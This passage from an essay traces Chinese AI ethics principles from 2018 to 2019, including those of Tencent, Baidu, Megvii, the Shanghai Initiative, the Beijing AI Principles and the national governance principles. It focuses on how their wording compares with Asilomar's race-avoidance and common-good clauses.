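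Earlier in the speech Ma had spoken in favour of competition. He said no company, city or country could refuse to take part in the "Olympics" of AI. If China and the United States did compete, each would spur the other on, and together they would push human knowledge "faster, higher, stronger". His word for the contest was *jingsai*, which the Shanghai Jiao Tong University copy of the Asilomar principles uses for an arms race. Ma also thought the two countries complemented each other, because the United States had advanced technology and China had plenty of uses for it. His argument is close to Zeng's later one for virtuous competition, and neither says who would enforce the rules in AI, as referees and drug testers do at the Olympics.

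Another speaker, Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the facial recognition company SenseTime, came closer to the language of harmony. He said that many Chinese companies had a wolf-pack culture and that he preferred sheep, who live in peace and treat each other well. He added that the Pacific was big enough for the AI of both China and the United States, adapting a line Xi Jinping had used about the two countries. But Tang used the sheep comparison mostly to give advice on negotiating with business partners, and he did not apply it to safety.

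Jason Si, the dean of Tencent's in-house think tank, turned Ma's questions into an English framework called ARCC (pronounced "ark", after Noah's), which stands for available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The Tencent Research Institute text calls for AI to be available to as many people as possible, for "inclusive and broadly-shared development", which is very close to Asilomar's clauses 14 and 15. It also has a heading on "human-computer symbiosis". Zeng's term is used here without the meaning he gives it, since the text under the heading says only that AI should enhance human wisdom and creativity, and gives AI no claims of its own.

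ARCC also includes a "precautionary principle" for advanced AI, under which developers should ensure that any future AGI or superintelligence "serves the interests of humanity". Asilomar's clause 23 is similar but adds "rather than one state or organization", which Tencent's version does not include. Under Tencent's wording, a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could still say that the system served humanity.

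Tencent went further in *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019), a World Economic Forum article for foreign readers. The company wrote that the sole purpose of AI development is the well-being of "humanity as a whole" and that AI must not advance the interests of some people over others. As written, this is a stronger common-good norm than Asilomar's because it covers all AI, not just superintelligence. It is hard to believe from a listed company that uses AI to earn money for its shareholders.

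The article is more useful as evidence of what Tencent's staff had read. It praises the Asilomar principles as an early effort of the same kind, so Tencent knew the list by May 2019. Tencent had parallels to the list's clauses on shared benefit and superintelligence, but none to its clause on racing. Tencent seems to have adapted the list for China by choosing which clauses to keep, although Ma had asked his four questions eight months earlier and may not have had Asilomar in mind. The article also argues that fear of human extinction should not hold back the technology. Tencent Research Institute's slide deck from April 2020, *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), keeps the sentence on AGI and still doesn't mention racing.

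### Xi's letter and the Shanghai Initiative

Li Qiang, Shanghai's Party secretary, read out a letter from Xi Jinping at the opening of the Shanghai conference on 17 September 2018. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), Xi wrote that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that all countries needed to cooperate more closely to deal with them. Wang's (2018) commentary in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* quotes the letter's main promise in Chinese as "共推发展、共护安全、共享成果". Each phrase begins with *gong*, "jointly", so China was offering to promote development, protect security and share the results together with other countries.

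The letter appeals to the common good in diplomatic terms, as sharing between states, much like the idea of a community of common destiny. Irakli Beridze, who headed the United Nations centre for AI and robotics, took the letter as a sign that China welcomed cooperation against misuse, according to the *China Daily* article *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018).

He's article is mainly about the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development (《人工智能安全发展上海倡议》), which was released at the conference the next day. The word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which is why the English title has both "safe" and "secure". Shen (2018), also in *Wenhui Bao*, wrote that the initiative came from a forum on "protecting the future of humanity", and that its drafters saw hidden dangers in AI but thought the response to them needed more work. *China Daily* attributed the text to "industry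 experts and academicians" without naming any.

The drafters wanted risk assessment and security oversight for "critical processes like self-improvement and self-replication of machines". Asilomar's clause 22 names the same two processes in the same order. Most similarities between Chinese and Western lists are weak evidence of borrowing, because by 2018 nearly everyone was writing about privacy and fairness, but this pair is much rarer. Security specialists might have thought of self-replication on their own, since computer viruses copy themselves, but they were less likely to add self-improvement, which worried people who wrote about superintelligence. The simplest explanation is that someone in Shanghai had read clause 22 or a summary of it.

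The Shanghai wording, at least in *China Daily*'s paraphrase, is also milder than Asilomar's. The Asilomar principles call for "strict safety and control measures", while the Shanghai text calls for assessment and oversight, which could allow an official to note a risk and let the work continue.

A second document helps with the question of who wrote the initiative. On 2 July 2019 a new expert committee on AI security issued an initiative of almost the same name, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019). The committee's director was the computer scientist He Jifeng, and the president of Donghua University in Shanghai was a deputy director. Their text had eight aims:

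- facing the future
- putting people first
- clear responsibilities
- privacy
- fair algorithms
- transparent supervision
- peaceful use
- open cooperation

Five of these match subjects that *China Daily* had reported the year before, including "facing the future", which seems to have been the heading that covered self-improvement. The 2019 text was therefore probably a reissue or revision, and some of the same people may have worked on both. This is an inference, because the committee did not exist in 2018 and the commission did not mention an earlier version.

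The commission said the initiative rested on "fully absorbing the consensus of AI security at home and abroad". This is a rare case of a Chinese body acknowledging foreign sources for its AI principles, though the commission did not name any. Together with the match to clause 22, this acknowledgment is fairly good evidence of norm diffusion, and better evidence than the general language about humanity in the company codes.

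The resemblance to Asilomar is looser on military AI. The 2018 drafters wanted to prevent threats to global peace from "the abuse of AI technologies in military fields". This covers far more than the lethal autonomous weapons in Asilomar's clause 18, but it opposes abuse rather than an arms race. Two armies could therefore race each other without either admitting to abuse, and a state could condemn its rival's use of military AI while continuing to build its own.

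The more speculative subjects soon disappeared from at least one of the conference's own texts. CSET's *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2020) is an American research centre's translation of guidelines that came out with the next conference, in August 2019. The guidelines cover algorithms, data, intellectual property, jobs and legal liability, and classify AI products as "tools" in an age of "weak artificial intelligence". They do not mention self-replication, military use or racing. The drafters planned to choose a few issues each year, so they may have just given these subjects lower priority, but they chose to start with problems that courts and companies already had.

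### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October that Baidu had become its first Chinese member. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded the body two years earlier to work out good practice with academics and civil society groups. Membership gave Baidu a way to learn foreign norms from the people who write them. The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation". Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that safety, fairness and transparency should not be "an afterthought".

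Membership in the Partnership on AI required little of Baidu. Members made no legally binding promises, as The Verge (2018) noted, though they had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" eight tenets. The Partnership had three working groups at the time, on labour and the economy, on safety-critical AI, and on fair, transparent and accountable AI. None was specifically about competition between developers, although the members were among the main competitors. But the Partnership gave a Chinese company regular contact with its American rivals on safety.

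Baidu's membership in a U.S. AI ethics group was politically awkward from the start. CNN (2018) pointed out that the United States and China were in a trade war over technology, and that China banned some of Baidu's new partners. Reuters' *Baidu- The first Chinese firm to join U.S. artificial intelligence ethics group* (2018) lists Baidu as one of four companies that the Chinese government had named national AI champions a year earlier. Baidu was therefore working with Google and Facebook on ethics after Beijing had chosen it to compete with them commercially.

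Baidu's membership lasted less than two years. *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (Knight, 2020) reported on 18 June 2020 that the company had left. Lyons said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, and Baidu said it was still discussing renewal. No other Chinese company had joined in the meantime.

Cost alone is not a convincing reason for Baidu to have left the Partnership. The Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 for-profit members. If those members had split all of it equally, each would have paid about $350,000, or roughly 0.002 percent of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. However, firms do cut small subscriptions in bad years, and nobody involved gave politics as the reason. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Knight that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. The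 US government had by then restricted trade with several Chinese AI companies, though not with Baidu. The most likely explanation is that membership had become less useful and more awkward for Baidu, so that even a modest fee was no longer worth paying.

The investor Federated Hermes recorded that Baidu "reaffirmed its active participation" in the Partnership in 2020. Baidu may have said this before it left or while it hoped to return. Either way, it wanted investors to know about the connection, which suggests that membership had some value as a signal apart from the working groups' activities.

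### The draft Joint Pledge

The broadest of the industry texts came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. A group led by a research academy under the industry ministry had launched the alliance in October 2017. It had more than 250 ordinary members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. On 31 May 2019 the alliance published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline and invited comments for a month. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives all 18 articles in English and describes the alliance as "pseudo-official".

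The opening articles put people first. Under article 1, signatories should prevent AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position", which agrees with Li's third principle and excludes Zeng's idea of AI as a partner. Article 2 says AI should advance "human civilization" and people's well-being. It does not contrast humanity with a state or a company, so it is a common-good norm only in the loosest sense. Article 4 opposes the "abuse" of AI that aggravates existing dangers or causes new ones. As in Shanghai, the wording attributes harm to abuse, although a developer who rushes can cause harm without abusing AI.

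Article 5 of the pledge is the most relevant to advanced AI. It requires that humans be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control". This applies equally to a factory robot or a self-driving car, although today the wording sounds like a concern about superintelligence. The pledge does not mention AGI, which both Tencent and the Shanghai experts had raised months before.

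Article 9, on diversity and inclusivity, places cross-border cooperation between a call for inclusive systems and a ban on discrimination by race or religion. Signatories should strengthen exchange across borders and "solidify" a consensus on governance. This cooperation means meetings and shared documents, whereas cooperation in Asilomar's clause 5 has the definite purpose of stopping teams from cutting corners.

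The pledge contains some of what clause 5 would need to work. Article 10 calls for ethical reviews and increasingly strong industry supervision. Article 11 calls for standards that make principles such as security and transparency measurable, and for the ability to test for them. If buyers or regulators used such tests, a careless firm would lose sales, and the payoff from cutting corners would fall. In the game described earlier, a lower payoff allowed trust between rivals to matter. A tested safety standard could therefore do more to prevent a race than a sentence condemning one, even though the standards were intended for quality control.

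Article 12, on sharing, could have the opposite effect. It encourages open-source tools and data, the sharing of AI's "development dividends" and a narrower "intelligence gap", and it calls on signatories to break up "data islands and platform monopolies". The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of the same month have a very similar clause against data and platform monopolies. This is the closest the pledge comes to discussing competition, and the drafters object that there is too little of it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competing teams means less safety. Open tools would let more teams compete, so spreading the benefits of AI in this way could also make a race more dangerous. The drafters were probably thinking of shopping and payment platforms, not of laboratories close to AGI. Still, Chinese texts that call for both openness and caution seldom discuss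 the conflict between them.

Under its final articles, the pledge would bind signatories very little. They undertake to obey the law, which already binds them, and article 16 encourages them to accept "society's supervision". The pledge contains no penalties, reporting duty or complaints procedure, and the alliance interprets the text itself. New America's translators could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version.

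The alliance later filled some of the gaps. It issued safety commitments in December 2024, and in July 2025 its parent academy and several partners published an expanded framework. According to ITHome (2025), a Chinese technology news site, the new version added international cooperation on safety governance and precautions against the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The academy planned to support it with disclosure and testing.

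### Megvii's code

Megvii (2019) published six principles on 8 July 2019: integrity, human oversight, robustness, fairness, accountability and privacy. The company promised that "we do not weaponize our technologies" and that its products should be available to everyone, regardless of age, gender or race. The principles do not mention racing, harmony or advanced AI. Megvii sold face recognition to banks, phone makers and city governments, and its principles dealt with the risks of that technology.

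The timing suggests a commercial motive. Megvii was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI*. According to Quartz, Megvii told investors in its prospectus about a new ethics committee and said that customers had to promise not to use its technology to infringe human rights. Such a promise passes much of the responsibility to the customer.

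Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive, explained the reasons a year later. He said that AI kept coming into conflict with ethics and law, and that a company that left these "time bombs" in place could face ruin, according to the magazine 新民周刊 (2020) (*Xinmin Weekly*). Widely accepted rules can also benefit well-placed firms and drive "spoilers" from the market, as the business site EqualOcean observed in *Megvii Publishes "AI Application Criteria", Becoming Industry Rule Maker* (Shang, 2019).

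### Why companies left out restraint

| Text | Racing | Shared benefit | Harmony | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, May 2018 | No | More equal access to technology | No | Only that AI should not surpass people |
| Tencent, from September 2018 | No | As many users as possible | "Symbiosis", with AI as an aid | AGI and superintelligence to serve humanity |
| Shanghai Initiative, September 2018 | None reported | None reported in 2018; "open cooperation" in 2019 | None reported | Oversight of self-improvement and self-replication |
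| Draft Joint Pledge, May 2019 | No | Shared "dividends", open tools | No | Only loss of control in general |
| Megvii, July 2019 | No | Products available to all | No | No |

Google's principles of June 2018, like the Chinese company codes, have no clause on racing, though they do rule out weapons. OpenAI promised to stop competing in some circumstances, but it was still a non-profit when it did so. The omission is therefore better explained by companies' commercial interests than by Chinese culture or censorship.

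A company can budget for engineering work that makes its own product safer, fairer or better at protecting privacy, and it can often sell the result. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), the English version of the Chinese engineering article mentioned earlier, gives several examples. The online bank WeBank worked on federated learning, a method by which several firms train a model together without pooling their customers' data. This protects privacy and gives the firms legal access to a better model. Researchers from Alibaba and Zhejiang University built a platform with more than a dozen methods for attacking and defending neural networks.

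Restraint in competition is different because it depends on the other firms. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and customers do not pay extra for its restraint. Rivals cannot easily agree to slow down together either, because China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in force since 2008, forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology, with some exceptions. But the law explains only why firms would avoid a promise to slow down. Clause 5 of Asilomar instead calls for firms to cooperate on safety standards while they compete, and article 11 of the Joint Pledge shows that Chinese firms could discuss common standards openly.

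The remaining reasons concern how Chinese companies saw their position. The state wanted AI developed quickly, and it would have been odd for a national champion to publish doubts about speed. Many executives also believed their companies were behind, so they were likely to take a norm against racing as advice to stay there. Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, told the Shanghai conference that two years earlier he had been very anxious because the foreign and Chinese giants were ahead and a thousand start-ups were moving quickly. He had concluded that Xiaomi had no choice but to catch up.

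Chinese firms might also have thought the norm of race avoidance irrelevant. In 2018 they were mostly applying AI to shopping, cars and medical scans, while people in California worried about a race to AGI. This explanation fits Baidu and Megvii quite well, but not Tencent, which wrote about superintelligence and still did not mention a race.

In May 2019 Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent nonetheless endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, a research academy's text that called for cooperation to avoid a malicious race.

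## The Beijing AI Principles, May 2019

The three companies only belonged to an industry alliance that endorsed the principles, and some reports overstated their role. This matters because a clause against racing is mostly advice to others when scientists sign it, but would be a promise about their own conduct if China's largest commercial AI developers signed it.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

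Yi Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) led their release on 25 May 2019. The accompanying release note lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes of automation and of computing technology, and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance as endorsing the text that day. The note names no companies, but Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), which gives an otherwise matching list, describes the alliance as "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent".

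Other accounts left out the alliance. TechNode and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* listed the three companies as endorsers in their own right. Hannover Messe's *China develops ethical guidelines for AI use*, on the German industrial fair's website, described them as companies "involved in drafting the code". The official list ends with "etc.", so a company may have signed separately, but neither the release note nor Xinhua mentions one that did.

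An alliance can sign a text without every member having read it or agreed to change anything. Six days after the Principles appeared, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a different body with all three companies among its vice-chairs, published the draft Joint Pledge. The companies were now linked to one text that opposed a malicious race and another that did not address the subject.

The government's role is also easy to overstate. MIT Technology Review described BAAI as an organisation backed by the science ministry and Beijing's municipal government. Hannover Messe wrote that the two had commissioned the code. TechNode thought it very likely that the ministry had approved the text, but pointed out that the State Council had neither written nor endorsed it. In the Nesta essay, Danit Gal described the drafting as a consultation with many parties. The name "Beijing" adds to the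 confusion because journalists often use it to mean the Chinese government. An online commenter, writing under Xinhua's headline, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation*, pointed out that here it meant a group of institutes and companies mostly located in the city. Officials could later build on such a text if it was well received, or ignore it with few consequences.

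### The fifteen principles

The principles fall into three parts, on research and development, use, and governance.

| Part | Principle | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | Benefit society, all mankind and the environment |
| | For Humanity | Serve human values and mankind's overall interests; respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
| | Be Responsible | Consider ethical, legal and social risks and act to reduce them |
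| | Control Risks | Make systems more robust, reliable and controllable |
| | Be Ethical | Make systems fairer, more transparent and easier to audit |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefit as many people as possible, especially those who are easily neglected |
| | Open and Share | Build open platforms, avoid monopolies, share the benefits |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Users should know enough to avoid misuse |
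| | Informed-consent | Tell people how AI affects their rights, and let them withdraw data when something unexpected happens |
| | Education and Training | Help people adapt psychologically, emotionally and technically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Be cautious with applications that could greatly affect jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | Build global governance, avoid a malicious race |
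| | Adaptation and Moderation | Revise rules as AI develops, without hindering its proper use |
| | Subdivision and Implementation | Write more specific guidelines for particular fields |
| | Long-term Planning | Study the risks of AGI and superintelligence |

Most of this was familiar by 2019. The part on use is less usual because it gives duties to the people who operate AI as well as to those who build it. The strictest rule in the document, at the end of "For Humanity", is that AI should not be used "to against, utilize or harm human beings". Xinhua's more grammatical version is "counter, use, or harm people". Taken literally, this would rule out every AI weapon designed to hurt anyone, far more than the Asilomar clause on lethal autonomous weapons covers. The drafters are very unlikely to have meant to deny the Chinese military all such weapons, which shows the risk of relying too heavily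 on any single phrase in the document.

### The race clause, phrase by phrase

"Harmony and Cooperation" is one long sentence. It opens with "Cooperation should be actively developed", which leaves out who should cooperate. The wording resembles Asilomar's "should actively cooperate", but "actively" is common in Chinese official prose, so the resemblance proves little. In its 2017 plan, for example, the State Council promised that China would "actively participate" in governing AI.

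The cooperation is meant to produce a "governance ecosystem" that crosses disciplines, domains, sectors, organisations and regions, and is global and comprehensive. Cooperation across organisations would include two laboratories in a race, and "global" would include two countries, though the sentence does not mention countries. Unlike a treaty or a standards body, an ecosystem has no defined parties or members, so it is hard to say when one exists or who has stayed out of it.

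The next phrase, "so as to avoid malicious AI race", is the document's only reference to racing. The Beijing AI Principles do not define "malicious" or connect the race with safety, a word that does not occur in the sentence. Safety appears eight principles earlier, under "Control Risks", as an engineering problem for whoever builds the system. The document does not make the Western argument that developers in a hurry skip precautions.

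Avoiding a race is one of the ecosystem's three purposes. Another is "to share AI governance experience", or what people have learned about rules and institutions. This is much easier than sharing safety research, because no company has to reveal how its systems work. The third is to "jointly cope with the impact of AI", guided by Zeng's "Optimizing Symbiosis". Coping with AI's impact means dealing with its consequences once it arrives, whereas someone mainly worried about a race would have written about how fast developers should go.

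### Asilomar's clause 5 compared

Zeng had catalogued the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles in 2018, so he knew their clause 5 when he drafted the Beijing clause. But the two clauses share little beyond cooperation and the word "race".

| | Asilomar, "Race Avoidance" | Beijing, "Harmony and Cooperation" |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | "Teams developing AI systems" | Nobody in particular |
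| Harm | Corner-cutting on safety standards | A "malicious" race |
| Remedy | Teams cooperate with one another | A global system of governance |
| Place | Fifth of 23, under research issues | Twelfth of 15, under governance |

The Beijing clause does not say who must follow it, so everyone can assume that the duty falls on someone else. The head of a laboratory who reads clause 5 knows that it is about laboratories. But because the Beijing clause names no addressee, it can also apply to states, which clause 5 leaves out, and by 2019 many people feared a race between the United States and China more than one between firms.

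Asilomar's version is clearly better at describing the harm to avoid. An outsider can in principle check whether a team ran the tests that a safety standard requires, but cannot check for malice in the same way. Malice is also the wrong thing to look for, because both sides in the two-developer game described earlier end up cutting corners although neither wishes the other harm. A norm against malicious racing would therefore not prohibit what either developer is doing.

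Ill will between rivals may still make matters worse. Its nearest equivalent in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is enmity. Reducing enmity increases safety, but the effect shrinks as more teams join. With five teams, and capability as important as in the earlier example, halving enmity raises the safety level from one fifth to two fifths, which still leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

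The Beijing remedy has more potential than Asilomar's. Asilomar's Clause 5 relies on rivals to restrain one another, which achieves little by itself in the game. A system of governance, with regulators and common standards, could also punish carelessness. But the Beijing AI Principles do not indicate who would build such a system or what powers it would have, so the advantage is only theoretical.

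Asilomar's race clause is a rule for research, listed with others on funding and openness. None of the seven Beijing principles for research and development mentions competition between developers, so an engineer who read only those would miss the race clause. The clause's heading does not mention a race either. The blogger greentfrapp (2019), working from the Chinese original, summarised the clause in *Beijing's AI Principles* as cooperation "between different fields and organizations", without mentioning a race. Xinhua's report also left out the race, although the report was largely about cooperation.

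### What "malicious" allows

The English phrase "malicious AI race" can be read in two ways. "Malicious" may refer to only one bad kind of race, or it may describe racing in general, as "senseless" describes war in general in the phrase "senseless war". The missing article before the phrase makes it harder to tell which is meant.

The rest of the document favours the narrower reading. "Open and Share" opposes monopolies, which implies accepting competitors. "Adaptation and Moderation", the principle after the race clause, partly warns against rules that hinder the proper use of AI. In his 2021 opinion piece, Zeng condemned "vicious competition" and recommended virtuous competition. The eight national principles that 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), the science ministry's expert committee, issued in June 2019 contain no race clause and encourage "open and orderly competition" (开放有序竞争). Zeng sat on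 that committee. People in these circles clearly accepted competition as long as it was conducted properly, and a country could try to lead the world in AI by 2030 without breaching the Beijing clause.

People can disagree about what counts as proper conduct, since hardly anyone thinks their own motives malicious. In May 2019, the month the principles were released, the US government restricted American sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A reader in Beijing could easily have taken "malicious" to mean actions like these restrictions, while a reader in Washington might have thought of stolen trade secrets or state subsidies. Both could have endorsed the clause in good faith, each believing it referred to the other side's conduct.

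### Race or competition in Chinese

The Chinese wording could narrow the meaning further, since the noun behind "race" might be *jingsai* (竞赛), as in "arms race", or *jingzheng* (竞争), competition. The usual Chinese equivalent of "malicious" is *eyi* (恶意), and *eyi jingzheng* (恶意竞争) is a set phrase in Chinese business journalism for practices like selling below cost to ruin a rival, spreading rumours about its products or poaching its staff. *Eyi jingsai* would be an odd expression. The Chinese clause therefore probably opposes malicious competition, in which case "AI race" was the translator's choice. This is loosely consistent with Greentfrapp's notes, which record no significant difference between the Chinese and English versions "except for some mistranslations" but don't list the mistranslations. The inference rests mostly on ordinary usage, so it is likely but not certain.

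If the Chinese does have *eyi jingzheng*, Chinese readers received a different norm from foreign ones. They were told to compete fairly, which no national champion would object to and which has no particular link to safety. A company could comply by not poaching its rivals' staff or attacking their reputations, while still rushing out its own products. Much of the resemblance to the Asilomar principles would then come from the translation. The same discrepancy occurs in the other direction, from English to Chinese, in the clause 5 heading of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's copy of the Asilomar principles.

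That would not make the English version deceptive. In their 2018 paper, Zeng and his colleagues had explained the Asilomar term as competition among researchers and nations, so they may have thought the two words were roughly interchangeable. "Race" does not look like a mistake either, because a later printing of the English text updated the translation of a political phrase in the preamble but kept "malicious AI race". Whoever chose the wording probably knew what worried foreign readers and wanted to show that people in Beijing had thought about it too.

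If the noun is *jingsai* after all, the clause is closer to Asilomar in both languages. The drafters would then have described AI in China with a word that suggests states racing for power, which would have been bolder to publish with the science ministry's backing. It would also be stronger evidence that they took the norm from abroad.

### Long-term Planning

The last principle, on more advanced systems, encourages "continuous research" on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. Augmented intelligence usually means people and machines thinking together, so it is an odd term to list with the other two, though it fits Zeng's interest in symbiosis. The principle also recommends considering "strategic designs" so that AI will always benefit society and nature.

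This carries out a recommendation in Zeng's 2018 paper that people who write principles should plan for AGI and superintelligence. The subject was unusual in 2019 for a text with a government ministry behind it. Gal went further and considered the document's long-term outlook unique among the world's AI principles, but the Asilomar principles, which came from a think tank, have a whole group of clauses on the longer term, and the Charter of OpenAI, a laboratory, is almost entirely about it.

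The principle is also much milder than its Western counterparts. Asilomar's clause 22 requires strict control of self-improving systems, while the Beijing principle encourages research and recommends thinking about designs, without setting a point at which a developer would have to stop. The Beijing AI Principles also treat superintelligence separately from racing. Two other principles come between the passages on AGI and racing, and neither passage refers to the other, whereas OpenAI's promise to assist a rival was about a race in the last stage before AGI.

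### Open and Share

The Beijing AI Principles call for open platforms, no monopolies over data or platforms, and "equal development opportunities for different regions and industries". "Regions" could mean poorer provinces or poorer countries. Either way, the phrase goes a little beyond the Asilomar clauses on shared benefit and prosperity, which are about who receives the gains. Under the Beijing principles, regions would also have a chance to develop the technology.

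An alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent was an unlikely supporter of a clause against platform monopolies. The wording may have made the clause easier to support, since it says only that building open platforms "is encouraged". The Beijing AI Principles also do not discuss how openness fits with "Control Risks". A developer can correct or withdraw a system that runs on its own servers, but has much less control over one that others have downloaded and changed. This loss of control matters more for the most capable systems, and "Open and Share" makes no exception for them.

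### The community of common destiny

Only the preamble uses the language of Chinese foreign policy. In the official English text, AI's "healthy development" should produce beneficial AI "for mankind and nature" and "support the construction of a community of common destiny". The later printing uses the newer translation, "a human community with a shared future".

The drafters did not rank the two aims. The first is Xi Jinping's formula, and the ministry might have been less receptive to a text without it. The second aim and the inclusion of nature are closer to Zeng's own concerns. Asilomar's clause on the common good does not mention nature. "For Humanity" contains a cosmopolitan norm, since it requires research to serve "the overall interests of mankind", and it covers all AI, while Asilomar's clause 23 covers only superintelligence. But the Beijing text has no equivalent of Asilomar's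 "rather than one state or organization", and it does not require China to give up any advantage.

### Reception in 2019

Zeng told Xinhua that the principles reflected "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society", and that he hoped for close cooperation between organisations, institutions and countries. The race clause, by contrast, does not mention countries. An official English version also served to open this dialogue. TechNode observed that Chinese researchers could read Western statements on AI ethics, while few people abroad knew about Baidu's or Tencent's, and that publishing in English invited the rest of the world to join the discussion.

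MIT Technology Review saw in the passages on privacy and freedom a "surprising willingness" to discuss such things in Chinese policy circles, though it wrote that they would be easy to dismiss as disingenuous. It also found the guidelines remarkably similar to Western ones. *From What to How* (2019), a review of methods for putting AI ethics into practice, came to much the same view, and noted that the principles had appeared three days after those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries to which China does not belong. The review's comparison table, however, includes only the Beijing principles for research and development. Those are the most conventional of the fifteen and do not include the race clause, so the table is no evidence that Chinese and Western authors agreed about racing.

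Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, were among the few early readers to notice the principles' aim of avoiding a malicious race through cooperation. They also found the wording generic and noted that such principles have no legal force. Hannover Messe complained that the code was so general that people could interpret it in quite different ways. TechNode thought the code had more substance than the OECD's principles and recommendations, which it described as bland single sentences. It still called the Beijing text a list of "feel-good sentiments" without concrete steps.

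Gal disagreed, and credited the drafters with an applied approach and "detailed and action-oriented goals". The critics have the better argument, because "Subdivision and Implementation" shows that someone still had to write the detailed guidelines. The race clause shows the problem most clearly. If a company released a powerful model a month early to beat a rival, people applying clause 5 could at least check whether it had skipped a safety standard, while people applying the Beijing clause would have to argue about whether it had meant well.

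Vague wording may have been necessary to get universities, institutes and an industry alliance to sign on the same day. Daly and colleagues partly defended modest language in general, because they thought that strong moral demands tend to provoke the behaviour they forbid. They argued that ethics works best when its claims are weak and it stays close to the work it is about, and that ethics at a distance has "hardly any effect in practice". The Beijing principles made weak claims and an AI researcher had led the drafting, but a global governance ecosystem is far removed from the decisions of any laboratory.

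TechNode raised a stronger objection, that China's use of AI made the principles hard to take seriously. It thought the drafters had probably acted in good faith, and gave examples of the obstacles they faced. In May 2019, the month the principles were released, Alibaba brought a city-management system with 1,100 facial recognition cameras to Shanghai. One of the principles asked for "sufficient informed-consent" from people affected by AI, which is difficult to obtain from everyone on a street.

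### Confusion with the national principles

Some websites now attribute the wrong text to Zeng's group. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles* gives the correct release date and academy but lists eight principles, from "harmony and human-friendliness" to "agile governance", that belong to the national expert committee's document of 17 June 2019. The English version of that document appears on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), where Zeng works. The mistake is understandable because the documents came out less than a month apart, the science ministry backed both, and both refer to harmony. But anyone who relies on such a page will wrongly conclude that the Beijing AI Principles never mentioned a race.

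## The national governance principles, June 2019

The *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which some websites mistake for Zeng's, were issued by a national expert committee on 17 June 2019. They contain no race-avoidance clause. Because the committee was closer to the government than the Beijing Academy was, the omission could show where official support for the norm stopped. It may also mean very little, since the Chinese company codes and Google's principles had no such clause either.

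### The committee and its chairman

According to the committee's Chinese release note, the Promotion Office for the 2017 plan set up the committee to encourage research on legal, ethical and social questions and to advance the global governance of AI. The office had representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates the committee's founding to February, while New America, relying on the chairman, dates it to March. The office may have decided to set up the committee at its work conference on 15 February and announced it later.

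Five of the seven members were academics: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng. The other two, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, were executives. Megvii published its own code three weeks after the national principles.

Xue, the chairman, is a scholar of public policy. According to his Tsinghua biography, he earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991 and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996. He is a counsellor to the State Council and a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution. He had already joined the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026) still describes him as chair of the expert committee. Xue and Zeng were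 both members, so unfamiliarity with race avoidance cannot explain why the committee left it out.

### Official standing

The committee's main task for 2019 was to draft the principles. It collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted various parties. The investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations for its first meeting. Science minister Wang Zhigang said in May that the work was under way, so the committee was already drafting around the time the Beijing AI Principles came out and may not have used them as a starting point.

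The committee wrote that the parties involved in AI development "should" follow the principles, but the principles were not law and it set no penalties. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, called them a framework for scientists and lawmakers. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, describes them as "aspirational" but lists them as "enacted" by the central government.

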